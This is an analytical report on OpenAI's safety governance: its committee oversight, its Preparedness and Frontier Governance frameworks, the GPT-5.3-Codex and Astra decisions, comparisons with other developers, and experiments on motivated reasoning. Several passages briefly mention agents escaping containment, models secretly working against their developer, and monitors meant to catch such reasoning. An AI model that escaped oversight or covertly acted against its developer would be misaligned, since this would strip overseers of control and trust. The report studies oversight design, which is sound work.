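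A committee may be powerful even if there are few formal requests, because managers who expect it to refuse a dangerous model will fix the model first or not submit it. Informal delays may matter more. A committee that can hold up a release until it is satisfied gives managers a reason to produce evidence, even if its members couldn't have found that evidence themselves. But it still has to know which questions to ask. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents.

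### Scope, staff and shared directors

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments to the attorneys general. It considered five met and eight presumably met, and found possible breaches of three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumably met include the contract behind the SSC's approval right and the regular meetings with the attorney general's office. Not For Private Gain, a critic that had studied both agreements closely, couldn't confirm that the contract or the meetings were in place.

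The group first complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows what "safety and security" covers. The phrase determines when directors must ignore shareholders and when the company needs the committee's approval. Running a risky test without monitoring seems to be a safety decision, but cutting the testing period from six weeks to one could be a decision about safety or about scheduling. If the company treats it as scheduling, the committee may never see it. OpenAI could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing the contract.

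Staffing is a more serious weakness. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those known work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may mean less than the group thinks. But it is consistent with the foundation's hiring, which, as far as is publicly known, has not included anyone to review safety reports.

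The group also objects that the two boards share most of their members. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, chief executive of the Latin American bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Their companies are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors then on the foundation's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want new ones quickly, but it also has good reason to want them to be secure.

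OpenAI's *our structure* defends the overlap by saying that sharing directors helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who see the company's budgets and launch plans are better placed to notice a safety problem than outsiders who meet a few times a year. Two separate boards might also each assume that the other had checked. But OpenAI keeps Kolter informed by letting him observe the company's board without a vote, and it could do the same for the foundation's other directors. The need for information is therefore a weak reason for them to vote on both boards.

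OpenAI had not publicly answered the questions about scope and staffing when the group published its report. In a statement to the Associated Press, it responded generally to criticism since the Hugging Face attack by saying that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. This response is relevant to whether the company has improved, but not to whether the SSC has staff to check this.

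Not For Private Gain isn't neutral. It calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and OpenAI had subpoenaed one of the report's signatories, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, during the Musk litigation. In 2025, however, Calvin told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Part of his later criticism is that the committee hasn't visibly done so, a claim OpenAI could easily disprove if it were wrong.

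### Paul Christiano and the promises due within a year

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Until 2021, he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later advised the US government on testing frontier models. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

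Clause 14 of the memorandum required "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, and Christiano arrived seven weeks before the deadline. If "current" meant a director already in office when OpenAI signed, his appointment wouldn't count. OpenAI had described a second director who would "transition" to the foundation's board alone, which sounds like someone already in office. Delaware's version requires two directors who don't serve on the company's board, and he clearly counts toward that.

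Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page harshly critical of the company, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, though it calls this the "bare minimum". The stricter reading would have made little difference. With Christiano included, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If OpenAI had instead moved an existing director off the company's board, eight of ten would have sat on both.

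The change matters more on the SSC, which O'Brien described in November 2025 as a panel of four. Kolter was then the only member who did not also sit on the company's board, so he would have needed at least two of the other three to form a majority. If those three have stayed, Christiano's arrival means two of the five members sit only on the foundation's board, and they need one more vote for a majority.

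Christiano also brings knowledge that a part-time committee needs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to "an acceptable level". He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stresses that these estimates are subjective. He also thinks reaching an acceptable level would require coordination among companies and countries. The SSC can't provide that, so he will need another test for approving a particular model, such as whether releasing it would increase the risk.

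Christiano brings expertise to OpenAI's committee, but one expert doesn't replace a staff. He is also keeping his government post, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government can no longer use him to test any developer's models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published its first annual report under clause 17. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026, when the company still had some weeks left to publish it. The report could satisfy the clause without mentioning the SSC, because it only has to demonstrate progress toward the mission. The group wants the report to include when the committee used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents and how many people work for it. These facts would be useful, and none of them would reveal how to build a model.

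California sued OpenAI in November 2026 without waiting for the report, and named the foundation as a defendant as well as the company, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The claims Xinhua describes concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and don't depend on the memorandum. The suit may still make the foundation's directors more careful, whether or not any of them could be personally liable.

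### How other developers compare

The other large developers can be compared with OpenAI on who appoints the people overseeing safety, who informs them, who can halt a release, and who can dismiss them or the chief executive. The table is simplified, and the entries for Anthropic's release decisions describe its 2024 and 2025 policies.

| Developer | Who appoints | Who informs | Who can halt a release | Who can dismiss |
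|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's board appoints the company's directors | Managers, through the company's board | The SSC, as well as managers | The foundation, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders, can remove the company's directors |
| Anthropic | A trust elects some directors, by design eventually a majority | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The trust can remove the directors it elects, and the board can remove the chief executive |
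| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet | DeepMind's managers and staff | Executives, advised by internal councils | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Managers | Zuckerberg and the executives under him | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through his control of SpaceX, which bought xAI | Managers | Musk and the executives under him | Musk |

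At OpenAI, shareholders can remove no more than a third of the company's directors (three of the current nine) in any 12-month period, and only the foundation can appoint replacements. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes. If votes followed ownership and the foundation opposed a removal with 26 percent of the shares, about 90 percent of the remaining votes would be needed to pass it. The SSC probably faces more danger from within the foundation than from shareholders. Kolter was to be the committee's chair when the restructuring took effect, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee that he will stay. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require advance notice of a new chair.

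Anthropic relies more on how its directors are chosen. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a growing part of the board. It can't halt a release itself, so a trustee who thinks a model is dangerous has to persuade the directors or replace them, which is hard to do in the week before a launch. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

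Managers hold day-to-day authority at Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who carries out the company's safety framework. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, the officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and told the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer also received staff reports of possible violations. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A founder understands the models and is hard for colleagues to ignore, but he also has a great deal of money and reputation invested in the company. At OpenAI, by contrast, Kolter is more independent of the managers but has less direct knowledge of the facts.

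After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure closer to OpenAI's that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's framework sends serious risks to internal councils, whose members work for the company they are judging. Alphabet's directors could overrule the councils, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the shareholder votes that elect those directors.

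At Meta and xAI, one person can replace almost anyone who might object. A controlling owner who cares about safety can stop a release faster than a committee can. If staff revolted over the delay, he could resist them more easily than OpenAI's directors could resist their staff in 2023, since shareholders can't remove him. But safety decisions then depend on his judgment. xAI was once a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024.

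The White House accord calls for a board committee. At Meta, this committee could demand test results and record its objections, which might embarrass Zuckerberg into delaying a model. If he still wanted to release it, he could replace the committee's members.

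## How companies turn a broad duty into thresholds and release decisions

Part-time directors can't go through every test result, so most release decisions follow the safety framework the company writes for itself. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised in April 2025 and had not updated since when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026.

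Suppose the model in the invented case is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company uses OpenAI's framework. People at several levels then have to decide what the directors' word "acceptable" means before the model can launch.

### From an imagined harm to a decision

A company first has to imagine how its model could hurt people. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, tests can measure it, people couldn't do the same damage without advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three dangers that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, and now handles it mainly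 through usage rules. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the scenarios behind each category. The choice of which dangers to track gets less attention than a release decision, but a danger that isn't on the list is unlikely to delay a release.

Companies then set thresholds, which OpenAI calls High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a hospital's network is "reasonably hardened" or how many systems count as "many".

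The AI research category has a more quantitative threshold. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because the acceleration will have lasted months before anyone can measure it. The framework's alternative is an earlier indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is harder to define.

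Staff then run automated tests, each with a warning score fixed beforehand. The framework doesn't give these scores, but the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 percent of a certain kind of task, and the team gives it 100 tasks. If the warning score is 60, a model exactly at the danger level will score below it by chance 46 percent of the time. Lowering the warning score to 50 reduces that to about 2 percent, but a safer model that solves 45 percent of such tasks will then set off a false alarm 18 percent of the time. Whoever chooses the score therefore decides how many needless delays the company will accept to avoid missing a dangerous model.

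Staff send the advisory group a report with the results and "any noteworthy observations", and the group makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a threshold. If the scores are below the warning levels, the group "may conclude" that the model hasn't. If the group wants more evidence, it can order a slower investigation by human experts. For the two worried testers, a lot depends on whether the report's writer considers their result noteworthy. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, so the testers could find out whether the summary mentions their result, though perhaps not before the launch.

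If the group decides that the model is High, the company needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means. Staff now have to list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. This is a real improvement on the phrase alone, but the company still chooses the required performance, and the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

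Suppose the model wrongly helps with 1 in 100 harmful requests, and monitoring software misses 1 in 20 of those cases. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1 harmful request in 2,000 gets through, so five of 10,000 attempts succeed. If the tricks that get past the model also get past the monitor half the time, 50 succeed. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what each success lets an attacker do, and the framework leaves that judgment to the advisory group.

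The group can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including accepting any remaining risk. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", so executives may decide without it. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within it. Members therefore depend for their seats on the person whose launch they might delay.

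Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by whether they require, encourage or only allow an action. The conclusion in their title is harsh but defensible, because a chief executive could follow every step and still release a model that the advisory group considered unsafe. There would at least be a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning.

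The last check is OpenAI's board. Its Safety and Security Committee "can review decisions", and its directors may reverse them "where necessary". The committee has since gained the clearer power to halt a release, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not added this power to the framework by September 2026.

### When a competitor takes more risk

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor did. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

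There is a reasonable argument for this. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model creates a 5 percent chance of a major cyberattack this year, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with strict safeguards or 0.3 with lighter ones. The strict safeguards would prevent little of the total risk and may block a lot of legitimate security work.

But the exception also lets the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on some scale and a competitor's score 50. OpenAI could drop to 51 and still be more protective. If the competitor then cut its safeguards to 40 to regain its advantage, OpenAI could drop to 41. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether it has met that condition, and each small reduction might pass.

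In its ordinary judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, the advisory group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". A competitor's release could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI formally changing its requirements, and OpenAI would then have no change to announce.

For similar reasons, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The pledge was in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the public may be no safer. The new policy relies more on publishing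 safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic's argument is hard to dismiss, but a commitment that lapses when competitors are close does not bind the company when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. It later delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A voluntary delay can protect the public as well as a promised one, but it gives a safety team no commitment to cite when managers decide against the next delay.

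Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is roughly similar to OpenAI's. It defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached such a level. DeepMind's own governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

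In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by skipping safeguards that the company's own framework required.

The dispute is about a table in the Preparedness Framework that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project argued that the model was High and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place.

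OpenAI relied on the risks column, which describes the danger of a model bypassing the company's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. OpenAI said the safeguards weren't necessary because the model had not shown this ability. The company also told Nolan that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify this in the safety report published with the model.

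The table gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for a particular risk and has no purpose if that risk is absent.

Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's position. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. A second table lists possible responses to long-range autonomy, including requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category. An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show it has addressed the danger. On that reading, a model without autonomy is still subject to the requirement, but OpenAI can meet it by presenting good evidence that the model lacks autonomy.

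The main question is then how good that evidence is. OpenAI said its conclusion rested on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the advisory group, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has said elsewhere that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, but it doesn't seem to have taken that approach with autonomy.

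A neutral reader could conclude that the text somewhat supports the Midas Project's claim that the requirement applied, but that nobody has proved a violation. The clause covers large-scale use inside the company, so a court would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. It would also have to decide whether the indirect tests were good enough. Courts often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that wrote them. That rule would hurt OpenAI, but no court has said whether it applies to a framework under SB 53. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

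OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding a sentence to the framework before the release. It had time, because by December 2025 it was already planning as though new models could be High in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025). Instead, it clarified the wording in the report on the model it was releasing, and so interpreted its own rule while it had a direct interest in the answer.

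### A second framework for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework SB 53 requires. The document also summarizes the company's compliance with the European Code of Practice. The table compares it with the older Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
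|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| A model at the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic halt, but no release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
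| Outside testers | OpenAI "will work with" them if it thinks a model needs it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input |
| Who judges safeguards | The advisory group, then the chief executive | The advisory group makes recommendations, with details left to the older framework |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they substantially advance what AI can do | Covered "in some cases" |
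| A competitor's riskier release | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions | No such exception |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down", which is right about the most important difference. Both frameworks describe the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but only the older one requires the company to halt. They differ less on outside testers than they appear to, because OpenAI decides when the older commitment applies. The newer framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, but it has no levels for manipulation and calls most of its levels for loss of control "exploratory".

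OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework covers specific legal obligations. This is a fair reason to separate the two documents, since companies promise less when their promises are binding.

The separation still makes it harder to hold OpenAI to its stricter promises. SB 53 penalizes a developer for not following its own framework, and OpenAI has now told the state that this means the newer framework, not the Preparedness Framework. If the company broke only the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would probably need another legal basis for a case, such as a false statement about how the company manages risk. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June instead of February, the Midas Project would have had no equivalent clause to cite, because the newer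 framework doesn't require particular safeguards at each level of cyber capability.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

One of the Preparedness Framework's firmest instructions is that if OpenAI has a Critical model, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". In 2025 the company had no such model and hadn't written the standard, but it expected to update the framework before it needed the standard.

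In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had made the designation without updating the framework, so protections were "being improvised at the moment of need".

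OpenAI had slowed training and announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching its Critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing a model needs, and OpenAI had applied it since August 7 whenever Astra used tools. For the release, OpenAI also strengthened the protections against harmful cyber activity. Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, warned that the added measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

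Whether these measures satisfied the framework depends on what "specified" means. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard or include it in the framework, so a list of protections in an internal document might count. The sentence about updating the framework first stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. The critics are right that OpenAI didn't do what it had led readers to expect, but it is harder to show that the company broke an explicit commitment.

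The timing matters even if the safeguards were good, because a company that writes its standard when a valuable model is nearly ready already knows which protections that model can pass with. Some details can reasonably wait, since it is difficult to design protections for an ability that no model has yet shown. But OpenAI could at least have settled beforehand who would approve the standard and what evidence they would need. It does deserve some credit for calling the model Critical, since it could have avoided the resulting delay, expense and criticism by finding the evidence inconclusive.

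### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

OpenAI has since started to require more written argument earlier in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a written framework for the practice.

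A safety case breaks a general conclusion into claims that people can check. Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November, is examining four such claims about whether a model might secretly work against its developer, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training didn't encourage such behavior, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

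Evidence against one of these claims is easier to find than evidence against a statement that safeguards are "sufficient". In the invented case, the two testers could name the claim their result casts doubt on, and whoever wrote the safety case would have to answer or visibly leave the objection unanswered. But someone must still choose the claims, decide how much evidence each one needs, and decide whether training may continue if the first three hold and the fourth is doubtful.

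The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 work in a similar way. One review comes before employees start using a model, so someone has to consider the risks of internal use before a launch date is close. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and doesn't say when the group must review them. If the group reviews only some of them, the staff who run the earlier reviews now have much of the discretion that the older framework gave the group.

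OpenAI has limited its own discretion more clearly with a few simple rules. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. An engineer can tell whether a training run is connected to the internet without deciding what is "sufficient", and an auditor could check later. OpenAI can still change these rules at any time, but openly changing or breaking them is harder for managers than interpreting a word like "sufficient" loosely.

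Safety cases and reviews therefore mostly move discretion to earlier decisions and to the people who write and judge the arguments. They also leave better records of how those people used their discretion. How much they constrain a company depends on whether someone independent reads the records and can stop the work.

By December 2026, OpenAI wanted competitors to accept some of the same requirements. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared standards under which developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step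 reasoning. A shared threshold could stop each company from choosing when it has to prove that its safeguards work. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments would have, so companies might still decide for themselves whether their proof is sufficient.

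## How people read vague instructions under pressure: experiments and other industries

People who have to decide whether a safeguard is "sufficient" often want a particular answer. A product manager wants to launch, and a safety tester may want to stay on good terms with colleagues waiting for her report. Researchers have studied how such wishes affect judgment, mostly with students playing for a few dollars and accountants working on invented companies. The stakes were much higher at Boeing and NASA, where engineers had to judge whether an aircraft or a space shuttle was safe enough to fly.

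### Choosing not to find out

People can escape a duty by not learning the fact that would trigger it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested how often people do this. In their experiment, a "decider" chose between two options that paid both her and a stranger. Option A always paid her $1 more than option B, but the stranger's payment depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing.

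| Option | Decider gets | Stranger gets if interests conflict | Stranger gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

One group of 19 deciders knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and 74 percent of them gave up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more. Another 32 deciders knew only that their interests were as likely to conflict with the stranger's as not. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent didn't, and most of those took the $6. When interests did conflict, only 37 percent of this second group gave up the $1. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

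Some deciders might have found the extra click a nuisance. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had deciders open one of two folders, so that looking took no more effort than not looking. About half still chose not to know, and the share of fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. But the sample was tiny, as those percentages fit seven of nine people and two of nine. Larson and Capra report a 2.8 percent probability of such a gap arising by chance, which matches a one-sided test on groups of that size. A two-sided test, which allows for a gap in either direction, would give 5.7 percent.

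Later work supports the finding but suggests a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies in which the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent. It cautions that some people stay ignorant out of inattention rather than a desire for an excuse.

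Whether people stay ignorant also depends heavily on the default. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua review, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they hid it. A company could apply this by automatically sending every unusual test result to its reviewers. In the invented case, if the two worried testers need a manager's permission to investigate further, he can stay ignorant by not answering an email, whereas under automatic reporting he would have to refuse to read the result.

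Deadlines make the problem worse. In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022) ran a similar game with 212 students and fined some of them €1 if they took more than eight seconds. The students in a hurry looked at the other person's payments less often and made more selfish choices. When everyone could see the payments from the start, time pressure had no clear effect on how selfishly they chose.

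In a follow-up, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse hid the deciders' own payments instead. Not knowing these gave deciders no moral excuse, yet those in a hurry still avoided finding out. They seem to have been avoiding a difficult choice. A company that wants its staff to seek out information should therefore give them more time or fewer decisions, because a warning about personal responsibility may not help someone who is avoiding another hard question under a deadline.

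Eight seconds of pressure is very different from a launch week, and safety testers, unlike these students, are paid to look for harm. The experiments are probably a better guide to the behavior of an executive who could order another test but doesn't.

### Choosing a convenient reading

People can also escape a duty by persuading themselves that it requires less. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes, but one was arbitrarily paid a higher rate. The better-paid person then divided the pair's earnings and kept 59 percent on average. Konow next asked the same people to divide money between two strangers in an identical situation, where they had nothing to gain. They still favored the better-paid stranger, whereas people who hadn't first divided money for themselves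 split it equally. Some of those who had taken more than half had apparently come to believe it was fair.

In another experiment Spiekermann describes, one person could propose splitting $10 equally, keeping $8, or tossing a coin to decide between the two. The coin toss gave the proposer $6.50 on average. Among proposers, 81 percent considered it fair, compared with 51 percent of the people on the other side. Proposers also guessed that 76 percent of the other side would agree with them.

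Managers who want to launch may similarly overestimate how much risk the directors would accept. Checking the managers' honesty wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they believe what they are saying. It would help more to ask the directors which of several hypothetical test results they would accept, before anyone knows which answer would allow the launch.

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes factors people think they should consider from factors they want to consider but know they shouldn't. The second kind has more influence when the first is vague enough to support several answers. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) applied this idea in four experiments on how people report uncertain facts that only they know. People stretched the facts in their own favor, but only to a limited extent. What they reported depended on how uncertain the facts were, even when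 what they stood to gain or lose by misreporting stayed the same.

Suppose early tests suggest that a safeguard fails 1 to 9 percent of the time. A manager who wants to launch can report "about 2 percent" and feel honest. If further tests narrow the range to 4 to 6 percent, he would have to lie to report 2 percent. More testing therefore gives the company better information and also makes self-serving reports harder.

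Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (1996), Hackenbrack and Nelson asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive accounting method, one that makes the company look healthier than a cautious method would. The auditors tended to allow it when the client posed a moderate risk to the audit firm, such as the risk of a lawsuit, and to refuse when the risk was high. Either way, they interpreted the accounting standard to support their decision.

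This resembles a safety team's work more than a game played for $6 does, because the auditors were using professional judgment to apply a written standard. It also suggests that a vague standard doesn't always lead to leniency, since people interpreted it in whichever direction protected them. A safety team that fears its chief executive will therefore probably read "acceptable" more loosely than one that fears a court. But a safety tester has only one employer, whereas auditors have many clients and can get by after losing one.

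### When loose standards make people more careful

For many years, American accounting rules made a company treat a lease much like a purchase with borrowed money if, among other tests, the payments were worth at least 90 percent of the equipment's value. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its books could lease a $10 million machine for payments worth $8.9 million, which complied with the rule but left the company with nearly all the obligations of a buyer.

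*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Officers given a looser standard agreed with one another more often and reported less aggressively than those given a precise one. The greater agreement is surprising, because people with more freedom would normally be expected to disagree more. A likely explanation is that a precise rule protects anyone who meets it, whereas an officer who relies on a loose standard may have to defend her judgment to a regulator or a court.

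Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the loose one, perhaps because officers with the loose standard were already careful. A board committee may therefore still be useful when a mandate is vague, especially at a company where nobody outside reviews the decision.

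Evidence from real audits suggests that managers evade precise and imprecise accounting standards in different ways. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002), 253 auditors at one large firm described 515 cases in which they thought a client was trying to manipulate its reported profits. Managers tended to design transactions around precise standards, but relied more on favorable judgments about ordinary transactions when standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the type of standard in this way. The study covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it misses the most successful ones.

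A developer could train a model just below a legal threshold for computing power, or train a larger one and judge the safeguards adequate. An outsider can spot the first tactic more easily, but may have no legal way to object to it.

Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when people knew nothing about what others did, but different effects when they had that information. Learning that others disobeyed had a much greater influence than learning that they obeyed. A safety team that hears about a competitor skipping tests may therefore need to hear about more than one careful competitor to offset that influence.

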